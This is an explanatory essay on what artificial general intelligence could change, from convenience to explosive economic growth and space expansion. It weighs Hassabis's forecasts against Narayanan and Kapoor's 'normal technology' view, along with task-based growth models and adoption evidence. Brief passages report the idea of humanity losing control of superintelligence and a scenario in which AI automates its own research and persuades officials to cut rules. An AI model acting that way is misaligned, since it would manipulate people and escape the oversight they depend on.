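# What artificial general intelligence could change, from everyday convenience to interstellar expansion

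## What AGI means and how large its effects could be

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the cognitive work people do, across nearly all fields, at a competitive cost. Researchers disagree about how close any system is to AGI, and they disagree far more about what its effects would be. Possible effects range from better software and less time spent on paperwork to machines that run most of the economy, invent most of its new technology and eventually carry human civilisation to other stars.

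### Definitions

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, spreads through most of the economy and prompts further inventions. Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. "AGI" and "superintelligence" describe what a system can do, while "transformative" describes its effect on society. AGI could therefore exist for years without transforming much if firms were slow to use it, and narrower systems could in principle transform the economy together without any of them being AGI. A system's effect also depends on its cost, since one that matched a good lawyer at ten times the lawyer's fee would change the practice of law very little.

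Usage in the literature is looser than this. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reports that "AGI" commonly means systems able to automate most of the tasks humans perform, which, read literally, includes physical work such as plumbing and nursing. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI laboratory Google DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, focuses on mental ability. According to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, he means a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) describes his proposed test of whether an AI with only the knowledge available up to 1901 could arrive at Einstein's discoveries of 1905. A system might automate a great deal of office work and still fail this test.

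How far AGI's effects reach depends on whether the definition covers only mental work or physical work too. Drug development illustrates this. Hassabis, who also runs the drug-design company Isomorphic Labs, said in Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026) that it takes an average of ten years to go from identifying a biological target to having a drug ready for the market, and that about one candidate in ten succeeds. Isomorphic plans to do nearly all the searching and designing by computer and use the laboratory to check the results. Human trials come after that. If design took four of the ten years, to use an illustrative figure, and AI cut that to nothing, the drug would still need six. AI might also pick better candidates, so that fewer trials fail, which could matter more than the time saved. But AI that works only on a computer would leave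 trials, manufacturing and construction to people or ordinary machines. AI that could also do physical work would remove that limit, or at least shift it to energy, materials and the time that experiments take.

### Five levels of effect

The possible effects fall into five levels, from the smallest to the largest.

1. Convenience. People save time and bother, and the economy looks much as it did. Hassabis's example in Fortune is a "universal assistant", a single program that follows its user from phone to car to smart glasses, deals with admin and suggests things the user might like.
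2. Higher productivity in some sectors. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, belongs here. DeepMind released predicted structures for some 200 million proteins at no charge, and Hassabis says that more than 3 million researchers use them. Structural biology changed a good deal, while retail and haulage carried on as before.
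3. A general-purpose technology. Electricity is the standard example: it reached almost every industry and made possible products that nobody had planned for. Yet income per person in the United States grew at roughly 2% a year both before and after factories electrified.
4. A lasting change in the rate of growth. The Industrial Revolution did this. World output had grown by a small fraction of a percent a year for most of history, and in recent decades it has grown by about 3%. Some economists and AI researchers consider a second jump possible, to explosive growth of 30% a year or more. At 3% an economy doubles in about 23 years, and at 30% it doubles in under three.
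5. A change in how civilisation is organised or where it lives. A permanent population beyond Earth that needed no supplies from home would be an example.

Electricity and the Industrial Revolution sit on adjacent levels, but these two kinds of effect are harder to tell apart while they are happening than the list suggests. If AI raised world output by a total of 20% over ten years and then had no further effect, growth would be nearly 5% a year for that decade instead of 3%, then drop back. During the decade, the increase would look permanent. For growth to stay higher, there must be a self-reinforcing process, such as AI that speeds up research into better AI, or factories that build more factories.

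The largest effects could also come without fast growth. Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into several doctrines. Adherents of the dominance doctrine expect the first builder of superintelligence to gain military and economic power over everybody else. Adherents of the extinction doctrine expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence, and probably to die out or permanently lose its say over the future. Either outcome would reorganise civilisation. Adherents of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over some or most human tasks without overturning the existing economic and geopolitical order. Some of them foresee almost complete automation, with humans still taking part as owners of capital and as consumers, so a person can expect extreme changes to jobs but only moderate changes to civilisation.

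### The Kardashev scale

The usual yardstick for the far end of the range is the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they use. The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed it in 1964 while thinking about how to detect signals from other civilisations. A Type I civilisation commands the energy supply of a planet, Type II that of a star and Type III that of a galaxy. Kardashev himself set Type I close to the energy use of the Earth in his day, about 4 trillion watts; the planetary version came later. The astronomer Carl Sagan turned the types into a continuous measure:

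K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

Here P is power in watts. Type I corresponds to 10¹⁶ watts, Type II to 10²⁶ and Type III to 10³⁶, so each increase of 0.1 in K means ten times the power. Humanity uses close to 20 trillion watts (2 × 10¹³), which gives K ≈ 0.73.

That number sounds closer to Type I than it is, since energy use would still have to grow 500-fold. At 2% a year, that would take a little over three centuries, and at 30% a year about 24 years. These are calculations rather than forecasts, because energy use need not rise in step with output, and nobody has shown that physical industry could keep growing that fast. They do show why people who expect explosive growth so quickly start talking about space. Type II, on Sagan's numbers, is about a quarter of everything the Sun emits, and the whole Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's output. A civilisation that ran on sunlight would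 have to move its collectors off the planet long before it reached Type II.

The scale is a limited measure of how much AGI might change because it covers only power use. A dictatorship and a democracy that use the same amount of power score the same.

### Hassabis, Narayanan and Kapoor

The statement that drew most attention to the possibility of interstellar expansion came from Hassabis, in a 2025 interview with Wired. Burleigh (2025), in *Top Google exec says AI will rival humans in just 5 years*, reported that he described an era of human flourishing "where we travel to the stars and colonize the galaxy" and added, "I think that will begin to happen in 2030." The headline version, that humans would colonise the galaxy in 2030, is stronger than what he said. His prediction was conditional on everything going well, and "that" may refer to the era as a whole more than to a launch. Wilkins,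 in *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us “Colonize the Galaxy”*, pointed out that the nearest star system is over four light-years away, so even a ship launched within a year of the interview and travelling at the speed of light would not arrive by 2030. This is a weaker objection to the claim that colonisation will begin by then, since beginning could mean starting a research programme. Two months later, Crouse (2025), in *AI Will Be ’10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution’*, quoted Hassabis's view that the change would also be "maybe 10 times faster".

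In February 2026 he was more careful, telling Fortune that if developers do things right, the world would be in a new golden era of discovery in 10 to 15 years, with personalised medicine, new materials and perhaps help with fusion, solar power or batteries. That would lead to abundant energy, which people would then use to travel to the stars, though he gave no date for this. By October 2026 he expected AGI within two to three years, sooner than he had before, according to Mint. These forecasts put the golden era 7 to 13 years after AGI, and star travel later still, so even on his optimistic view most of the wait comes after AGI. His wording also deserves some caution. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO*, he explained that he was being deliberately provocative when he spoke in May 2026 of standing in the "foothills of the singularity", because he wanted governments and economists to prepare.

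The best-known opposing position comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, as a tool people can and should keep under control. They expect its economic and social effects to unfold over decades, because those effects depend on product development, adoption and institutional change, which are slow even when AI models improve quickly.

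Narayanan and Kapoor's word "normal" misleads many readers. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies and also call both transformative, a word that some other writers on AI reserve for changes on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), adds that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable, and that they expect larger effects on labour than many economists do. Their disagreement with Hassabis is therefore only partly about the size of AI's effects. They also disagree about speed, since the decades they expect are hard to reconcile with a change ten times faster than the Industrial Revolution. They disagree about autonomy too, because Narayanan and Kapoor reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species that determines its own future. They also think AI can be kept under control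 without drastic policy or a scientific breakthrough, which few people who expect superintelligence soon would accept.

*AI as Normal Technology* describes a world with AI far more advanced than today's, but does not claim to know what comes after it. It compares our position to the start of the Industrial Revolution, when people could usefully have prepared for factories but could not have foreseen computers. The paper does not rule out starships in some later century, but it denies that rapid progress in AI models would bring such things close. One critic, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks this framing avoids the main question, which is whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has. That is a fair criticism of how the paper treats the size of AI's effects, but it does not refute the argument about their speed.

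### What AI systems can do in late 2026

In software, the strongest systems now finish tasks that would take a skilled person many hours. METR, which measures AI abilities, tracks the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) gave at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the limit of what METR's tasks can reliably measure. In mathematics, models have moved from exam questions to research. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported that many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and that OpenAI warned of possible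 errors in the rest. The models' weaknesses probably matter more for ordinary work than these advances do. *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026) lists the gaps Hassabis named in April: models do not keep learning from new experience as people do, they lose track of information over long tasks, and they still make basic logical mistakes. Physical skill lags further behind. Early in 2026 Hassabis told Fortune that robotics still needed more research, though he expected breakthroughs within about 18 months.

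### From tasks to the stars

Many steps lie between these systems and a settled galaxy. AI first has to take over enough tasks to raise output noticeably, and the tasks it cannot do must not limit total output too much. Firms, hospitals and governments then have to adopt it, which is where Narayanan and Kapoor expect most of the delay. For growth to keep rising, AI also has to speed up research, including research on AI itself, and the extra discoveries have to be useful. The next requirement is automated factories and robots that can make more factories and robots, along with the energy to run them. Expansion into space requires the same ability under worse conditions, with industry that works in orbit or on the Moon and relies less and less on parts from Earth. Probes to other stars come last, and even at close to the speed of light they would take years to reach the nearest one.

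A person can consistently accept one step and reject the next. An economist might expect AI to do most office work but economic growth to stay below 10% a year, because building houses and running hospitals also take manual work. An engineer might think self-expanding factories are possible but doubt that they would ever pay for themselves off Earth. Changes in work, income and political power, however, can begin as soon as AI takes over tasks that people are paid to do, and they affect who decides whether the later steps happen.

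## How much output grows when AI takes over tasks

Economists who study automation usually break work down into tasks rather than jobs. An accountant enters figures, checks them, explains them to clients and decides what to do when two records disagree. If software takes over only the data entry, the firm gets the same accounts for less money and the accountant has time for other work. How much total output rises depends on how many tasks AI takes over, how much cheaper or better it does them, and how much production depends on the tasks people still do. Low estimates of AI's effect come mostly from the first two factors, while the debate about AGI is mostly about the remaining tasks.

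### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known low estimate comes from *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. It uses a version of Hulten's theorem, in which a cost saving in one part of the economy raises overall productivity by roughly that part's share of GDP multiplied by the percentage saved. If haulage were 3% of GDP and its costs fell by 10%, productivity would rise by about 0.3%.

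MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists the inputs to Acemoglu's estimate of how much AI could raise productivity over ten years. He put the share of GDP in tasks that AI could affect at 20%, and assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of that work in that time, or 4.6% of GDP. In those tasks, AI would cut labour costs by 27%. Labour accounts for 53.5% of the tasks' value, so their total costs would fall by about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a ten-year gain of 0.66%, or about 0.07% a year, in total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. GDP would rise somewhat more, by 1% to 1.5%, because firms would also invest in new equipment.

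These inputs describe the first wave of generative AI. The 27% saving averages two early experiments, one with ChatGPT on professional writing and one with an AI assistant in customer support. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, a rather different technology. The first draft put the gain at 0.71%, then lowered it to under 0.55%. Acemoglu's reason, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), was that many of the tasks AI would reach later depend on context and have no objective measure of success from which a system could learn. No model could finish a 16-hour software task when he chose these numbers.

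### Replies and revisions

Most critics have disputed the inputs. The economics blog Marginal Revolution called a gain of 0.71 percentage points plausible, but per year rather than per decade. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel reached almost the same figure with Acemoglu's formula. They assumed that AI could affect 60% of GDP, that half of this would be worth automating, that the saving would be 40% and that labour's share was 57%, which gives 6.8% over ten years. None of their inputs is more than about three times Acemoglu's, but the formula multiplies them, so the result is ten times as large. In a 2026 paper hosted by the AI company Anthropic, Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and three others used a similar formula with three sets of inputs and got 0.7%, 3.1% or 13.4% over the six years to 2030. In their extreme case, AI affects half of all tasks and firms use it in 60% of the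 instances where it could help.

The essay *contra acemoglu on ai* makes a different criticism, that Acemoglu claims to cover all of AI's effects on the economy but leaves out the most important ones, above all its effect on research. It argues that heavier use of computing in research could double productivity growth, even without anything as dramatic as AGI. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) similarly attributes most of the gap between high and low estimates to different expectations about AGI. It says that AI researchers expect AGI and economists, with a few exceptions, do not, so the low estimates consider only recent models such as GPT-4.

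Economists can expect much better AI without expecting explosive growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026) expect AI's rapid improvement, which they think has already begun, to continue, but they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They find 4% to 5% a more reasonable baseline, which would still be huge by recent standards.

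In a recent essay, which Inc. Russia summarised, Acemoglu kept his forecast that AI will replace about 5% of what people do over ten years and add about 1.5% to GDP. He conceded that models have improved faster than he and other experts expected, but he sees few finished applications that firms can easily adopt and that change how they produce things. Business Today's *'AI won't take your job anytime soon'* quoted him calling the 5% "no more than a guesstimate". According to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka abartılıyor mu?*, a Turkish summary of an interview he gave to Fortune, he thinks a real leap in productivity would need systems close to AGI, and that current ones cannot read social context or replace human judgment where it matters. His estimate is therefore a forecast for a decade in which AGI does not arrive or does not spread, and it is compatible with AGI having a large effect.

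Economists disagree about how much AI has contributed to the recent rise in US productivity growth. Erik Brynjolfsson, who co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI, put growth in 2025 at around 2.7%, against an average of 1.4% over the past decade, and took this as a sign that AI was starting to raise productivity (The Decoder, *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*). Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on total productivity appears small so far and that the recent pickup probably has older causes. Still, if AI caused even a tenth of the extra 1.3 percentage points, it would have added 0.13 points in a single year, about twice Acemoglu's yearly average. The comparison is rough, because Brynjolfsson's figure measures output per worker, which also rises when firms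 buy more equipment.

Hulten's theorem works only for small changes, when each task's share of GDP stays about the same. AGI would make some tasks enormously cheaper, which would change their share of GDP, and better inputs to the theorem cannot correct for this.

### Bottleneck tasks

A bottleneck task is one that cannot be automated but that the rest of production depends on. If AI could draw perfect house plans in a second, but the number of bricklayers, electricians and plots with planning permission stayed the same, the number of houses built would barely rise.

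How tightly such a task holds back the total depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily the economy can make up for a shortage of one task's output with more of another's. If the elasticity is above 1, plenty of one thing can replace another, and a few leftover tasks do little harm. Below 1, tasks complement each other. At zero the economy needs them in fixed proportions, as a car needs four wheels however many engines the factory has. With an elasticity of 0.5, and people staying in the tasks they already do, the formula is simple:

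output = 1 / (s/A + (1 − s))

Output is 1 / (s/A + 1 − s), where s is the share of tasks that AI has taken over, A is how many times more productive those tasks have become, and output starts at 1. If AI takes over half the tasks and makes them ten times as productive, output is 1 / (0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.8. If it makes them a hundred times as productive, output is about 1.98, and it stays below 2 however productive those tasks become.

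| Share of tasks automated | Output if they become 10 times as productive | 100 times as productive | Without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | no cap |

Going from 99% to 100% automation adds less than a tenth to output if machines are ten times as productive as people, but doubles it if they are a hundred times as productive. The final 1% therefore matters more as AI improves, and if AI becomes extremely good, it matters more than all the automation before it.

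The limit is considerably higher if workers can move to other tasks. If everyone who lost a task could switch to one of the remaining ones and do it equally well, output at the same elasticity could reach at most 4 times its original level instead of 2 when half of tasks are automated, and 400 times instead of 20 at 95%. The real limit falls somewhere in between, since a paralegal cannot become a nurse in a month. In either case, output is still capped as long as people must do at least one essential task.

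Output can also grow very fast for a while even if its level is capped. A 20-fold rise would be about 16% a year if spread over 20 years and about 6% a year over 50. So anyone who argues that bottlenecks rule out explosive growth for a decade or two has to address how quickly AI will take over tasks, as well as whether it will take over all of them.

The economist William Baumol noticed a similar pattern in the 1960s while studying the performing arts. A string quartet needs as many players and as many minutes as it did in Beethoven's day. Musicians' pay still has to keep up with pay elsewhere, or fewer people would become musicians, so concerts get more expensive compared with factory goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Over time, a larger share of spending goes to things that have not become easier to make, and less to those that have. Farming, for example, once employed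 most people, but after two centuries of better machines and seeds it makes up about 1% of the American economy.

The formula produces the same effect. After AI makes half of all tasks ten times as productive, the other half takes 91% of spending. After AI makes 95% of tasks a hundred times as productive, the remaining 5% takes 84%. Further improvements to AI then apply to only 16% of GDP, and each adds less than the one before.

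### The last few tasks

Aghion had studied this problem earlier with Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, published in a 2019 National Bureau of Economic Research volume. They assumed that tasks complement each other and that machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Growth is then steady, even as the share of automated tasks approaches 100%. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, long-run growth is about twice the rate at which the remaining share shrinks. If machines took over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, the economy would grow by about 2% a year, which is close to the US growth rate over more than a century of automation.

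By the same relationship, explosive growth of 30% a year would require the share of tasks left to people to shrink by roughly 12% a year, provided that the economy also built machines fast enough. That share would halve about every five years and fall from half of all tasks to a twentieth in about 18 years. This is far faster than anything in the past, but it does not require AI to take over everything at once. If AI did take over everything, output would grow in proportion to the stock of machines, and if technology also kept improving, the growth rate would keep rising.

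Charles Jones returned to the subject with Christopher Tonetti in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They fitted a model with "weak links", tasks that hold back total output, to the history of American automation. They found that growth accelerates, but slowly, because people improve slowly at the tasks they keep. Relying on history is reasonable, since there is no other data, but someone who thinks AGI will take over tasks much faster than tractors and computers did has little reason to accept their estimate of how quickly growth will accelerate.

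However, not every task left to people is a bottleneck. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) separates bottleneck work from supplementary work, which the economy could keep growing without. He counts producing food and energy, delivering goods, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science as bottlenecks. His examples of supplementary work include the arts, hospitality and customer support. If AI did all the bottleneck work and people did only the rest, human labour would no longer cap output.

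Restrepo argues that no bottleneck work would stay exclusively human, even if people specialised in what they do relatively well, as trading countries do. If only people did it, the output of that work would stay fixed while everything else expanded. Its value would rise until it was worth using computing power to do it, however much that took. Once computers can do all the bottleneck work, human labour adds to what machines produce instead of multiplying it, and output grows at the same rate as computing power. A later section covers wages.

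This depends on Restrepo's assumptions that some finite amount of computing can replicate every kind of work, including physical work and work that seems to need a human touch, and that computing power will grow without limit. He explains what would happen if AI took over the last tasks, but does not show that it will. By his figures, the world's computing capacity grew from about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 1980 to about 10¹⁸ in 2007, or roughly 29% a year. Output growing at that rate would be right at the edge of explosive growth. But when the work is physical, Restrepo counts energy along with computing power, and the supply of energy has grown far more slowly. Growth would then be limited by how fast industry can build power stations and machines, rather than by the tasks people do.

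It is also hard to tell when AI has fully taken over a task. Acemoglu has dictated to speech-recognition software since 1997, when he began to have trouble with his hands. In an essay summarised by Inc. Russia, he wrote that one version was advertised as 99% accurate, but the remaining 1% can change the meaning of a sentence, so he has to reread every letter. The software does 99% of the job measured in words, but checking takes as long as it did before and needs a person who knows what the letter should say.

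Other bottlenecks come from rules. A hospital may need a doctor's signature, and a building may need a permit, however good AI's judgment is. Legislators could remove these rules, unlike physical laws, but the rules can last a long time.

### Evidence from software

Software is a good place to look for bottlenecks because AI already writes a large share of the code and development teams record almost everything they do. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output within a year. The company measured output in merged pull requests. A pull request is a package of code changes that a developer submits for checking before it is added to the product. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and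 its main estimates use the 564 developers active for at least three months. They submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests each per month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

AI may not have caused all of that increase. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they first used AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose use stayed the same, including 113 who never used the tools. By this comparison, AI had raised output to about 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026. Output rose about 12% when developers started using AI, and most of the rest of the gain came as they used it more. The company did not assign the tools at random, so heavy users may include people who were speeding up anyway. Estimates of the average effect since adoption also range from 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method. The size of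 AI's effect is therefore uncertain, though a fairly large one seems more likely than none.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the extra pull requests did not come simply from splitting work into smaller pieces. Features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance. The gain was about 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but only about 12% in older ones, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months. Because the company gave its developers unlimited access to AI tools and had a lot of new code, the researchers treat their results as an upper bound on what a typical firm could expect.

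Writing code sped up much more than checking it. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. The share that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got written comments from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Even so, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 22% longer from first commit to completion than comparable ones by the same authors. The share of changes the company had to reverse did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but this measure would miss problems that take a year to appear.

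So review was the bottleneck, and the company dealt with it largely by handing it to machines. Someone who expects AGI to remove bottlenecks one after another would predict this. It is harder to tell whether the company actually automated review or partly stopped doing it, and a count of pull requests would look the same either way.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, looked at finished software as well as coding. They found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. The bottleneck formula can reproduce that gap. If AI makes one part of the work 2.8 times as productive and releases rise to 1.3 times their old level, that part would be about 36% of the work needed to ship a release. Making it infinitely fast would then raise releases to only about 56% above the old level. This calculation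 is only illustrative, because 180% is the top of their range and some of the extra activity may be worth little. For example, developers who can generate code easily may try three versions and keep one.

The downloads suggest a limit that faster development cannot remove, because a release adds to the economy only if somebody uses it, and people have limited time for new software. Some of the missing gain might still appear later, since users can take a while to find a good program. The rest would depend on whether people want more software.

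## How fast a capable technology spreads

People can take a long time to start using a technology that already works. The length of this delay is a central dispute between those who expect AGI to change the economy within a few years and those who expect it to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it will take decades, based on four premises: AI progress passes through separate stages, each stage has its own speed limits, fields where mistakes are dangerous lag furthest behind, and people and organisations stay in control throughout.

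### Stages and speed limits

Researchers first invent methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Companies turn the methods into products, some people start using those products, and eventually organisations, laws and habits adapt. Narayanan set out these stages in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference.

| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it down |
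|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Trials of how much professionals gain | Unreliable results, and the last details of making a product work |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Time to learn, and safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

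If the stages are separate, a sudden advance in methods may not change the economy suddenly. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but practicing law is different from answering exam questions. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast.

Their best example of a delay between methods and products is the self-driving car. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, since losing a game did no harm. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but developers had to show that the cars were safe on easy roads before collecting data on harder ones, and this took more than two decades. Office work has milder versions of the same problem. Much of the knowledge in an organisation is not written down, and privacy concerns discourage firms from pooling data.

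Users are also slow to adopt new technology. A study found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, or 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week.

### Medicine and the sepsis tool

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that fields where mistakes are dangerous are decades late to adopt new AI methods. They cite about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They give safety as a major reason, because it is hard to anticipate how a complex model will behave in every situation.

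Their main example is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, built by Epic, a large American supplier of medical-records software. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting that the doctor suspected sepsis. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care* reports that when University of Michigan researchers checked the tool at their own hospital, it missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis and raised alerts for thousands who did not. Epic objected that the researchers had not calibrated it for their patients and had defined sepsis differently. According to University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), a later study used only data from before patients received treatment or tests, and the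 tool did no better than a coin toss.

This is good evidence that such systems are hard to test, but weaker evidence that hospitals adopt them slowly, because the Michigan hospital was using the tool before anyone had published an independent test of it.

Radiology fits the argument better. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Narayanan's slides show projections that the profession will grow for decades, although nobody seems to have identified an ability at which radiologists still beat AI. He suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks. If so, task-based estimates of AI's effect on output could be too high even when they are right about what AI can do.

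### Factory electrification

People who expect AI to take decades to spread draw largely on history, above all the electrification of factories. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how factories moved between 1880 and 1930 to a separate electric motor on each machine. This saved energy, but Devine considers the increase in output per unit of capital and labour more important.

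Factory owners who replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. Once each machine had its own motor, they could arrange machines in the order of the work instead of around the shafts. That took new buildings, new ways of managing, and changes in hiring and training, which firms had to work out by trial and error.

Electricity's productivity gains were delayed partly because electricity took time to spread and partly because owners had to learn how to use it. The economic historian Paul David (1990) wrote that an observer in 1900 might have said that electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Narayanan and Kapoor apply the phrase to the nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. But dynamos were not everywhere in 1900, since David also reports that only 3% of American homes had electric lighting in 1899.

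Electricity supplied 80% of manufacturing power by 1930. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) studies this change using records of individual North Carolina manufacturers from 1905 to 1926. Manufacturers that electrified raised their productivity and output compared with those that did not. Factories near hydroelectric plants were more likely to electrify, and the paper attributes delays partly to the state of power transmission and financial markets. This evidence suggests that AI should spread faster than electricity did, at least for work done on a screen, because most offices already have computers and an internet connection. Offices would still have to reorganise their work.

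### Who stays in control

Narayanan and Kapoor favour overseeing AI through audits, monitoring, automatic fail-safes and strict limits on what each system can access. They argue that having a person approve every decision would either cancel the benefit of automation or turn into rubber-stamping. They expect a growing share of jobs to consist of overseeing AI, mostly because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth buying. They point to self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo leads the field, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. If they are right, oversight also slows adoption, because firms will hesitate to hand whole jobs over to AI.

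This premise depends on AI not becoming much more capable than people who use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or persuading others to act against their own interests. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. This counts against the prediction but doesn't settle the matter, because Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to such tests on the grounds that people often give to charity voluntarily.

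### The replies

The most detailed reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research. The group thinks advanced AI won't spread slowly, because the most aggressive adopters set the pace. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor answered with an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors in 2024 reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. The questions were different, but the sixfold gap makes it hard to rely on either number alone.

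The AI Futures Project also denies that there are fixed speed limits. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the decades that self-driving cars needed may only reflect how inefficiently current AI learns from data. Teenagers already have about sixteen years of experience of the physical world when they start, which weakens the comparison. Still, the history of self-driving cars doesn't rule out AI that learns faster.

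The group's most important claim is that only AI companies, governments and armed forces need to adopt AI quickly. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own models. They could automate their research, build far more capable systems and use those systems to overcome other delays, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape. Hospitals and law firms could then be as slow as Narayanan and Kapoor expect without delaying the largest changes.

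Narayanan and Kapoor declined to reply point by point, saying that the group mostly talked past them, but they did answer this claim. They argued that AI that improves its own design would still face external limits, though they conceded in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if such self-improvement happens. Their answer is more convincing for some limits than for others. A better-designed AI cannot make a ten-year follow-up study finish in one year, but it might help make the case for changing a licensing law. They left military AI out of the original essay, so their argument doesn't cover one of the three groups of adopters.

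Helen's essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that institutions adopt technology slowly, and says that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. But it argues that slow adoption does not make AI a normal technology, because the slow pace is evidence about institutions more than about AI. Helen also doubts that electricity is the right comparison, since earlier technologies complemented human thinking and AI imitates it. For speed of uptake, Helen prefers the comparison with smartphones, search engines and social media, which spread in years.

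Narayanan and Kapoor noted in their 2025 guide that comparing ChatGPT's early growth with that of social networks is misleading, because social networks become more useful as more people join. This does not address the objection that a technology able to think might do some of the adapting itself.

Binder makes a more specific version of that objection, arguing that AGI workers would spread more like skilled newcomers to a labour market than like machines. Factories had to be rebuilt around electric motors, but a firm that hires an experienced bookkeeper provides a desk and a login, and the bookkeeper does most of the adapting. On this view, organisations would not have to change before they could benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about unwritten knowledge partly answers this, though new employees usually pick up such knowledge within months. Legal barriers are a better answer, because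 a foreign-trained doctor may wait years for a licence, and in most places an AI system cannot hold one at all.

Binder's argument is about AGI, but every adoption figure so far is for weaker systems. These figures can show how fast today's AI is spreading, but not how fast AGI would spread.

### What the adoption figures show

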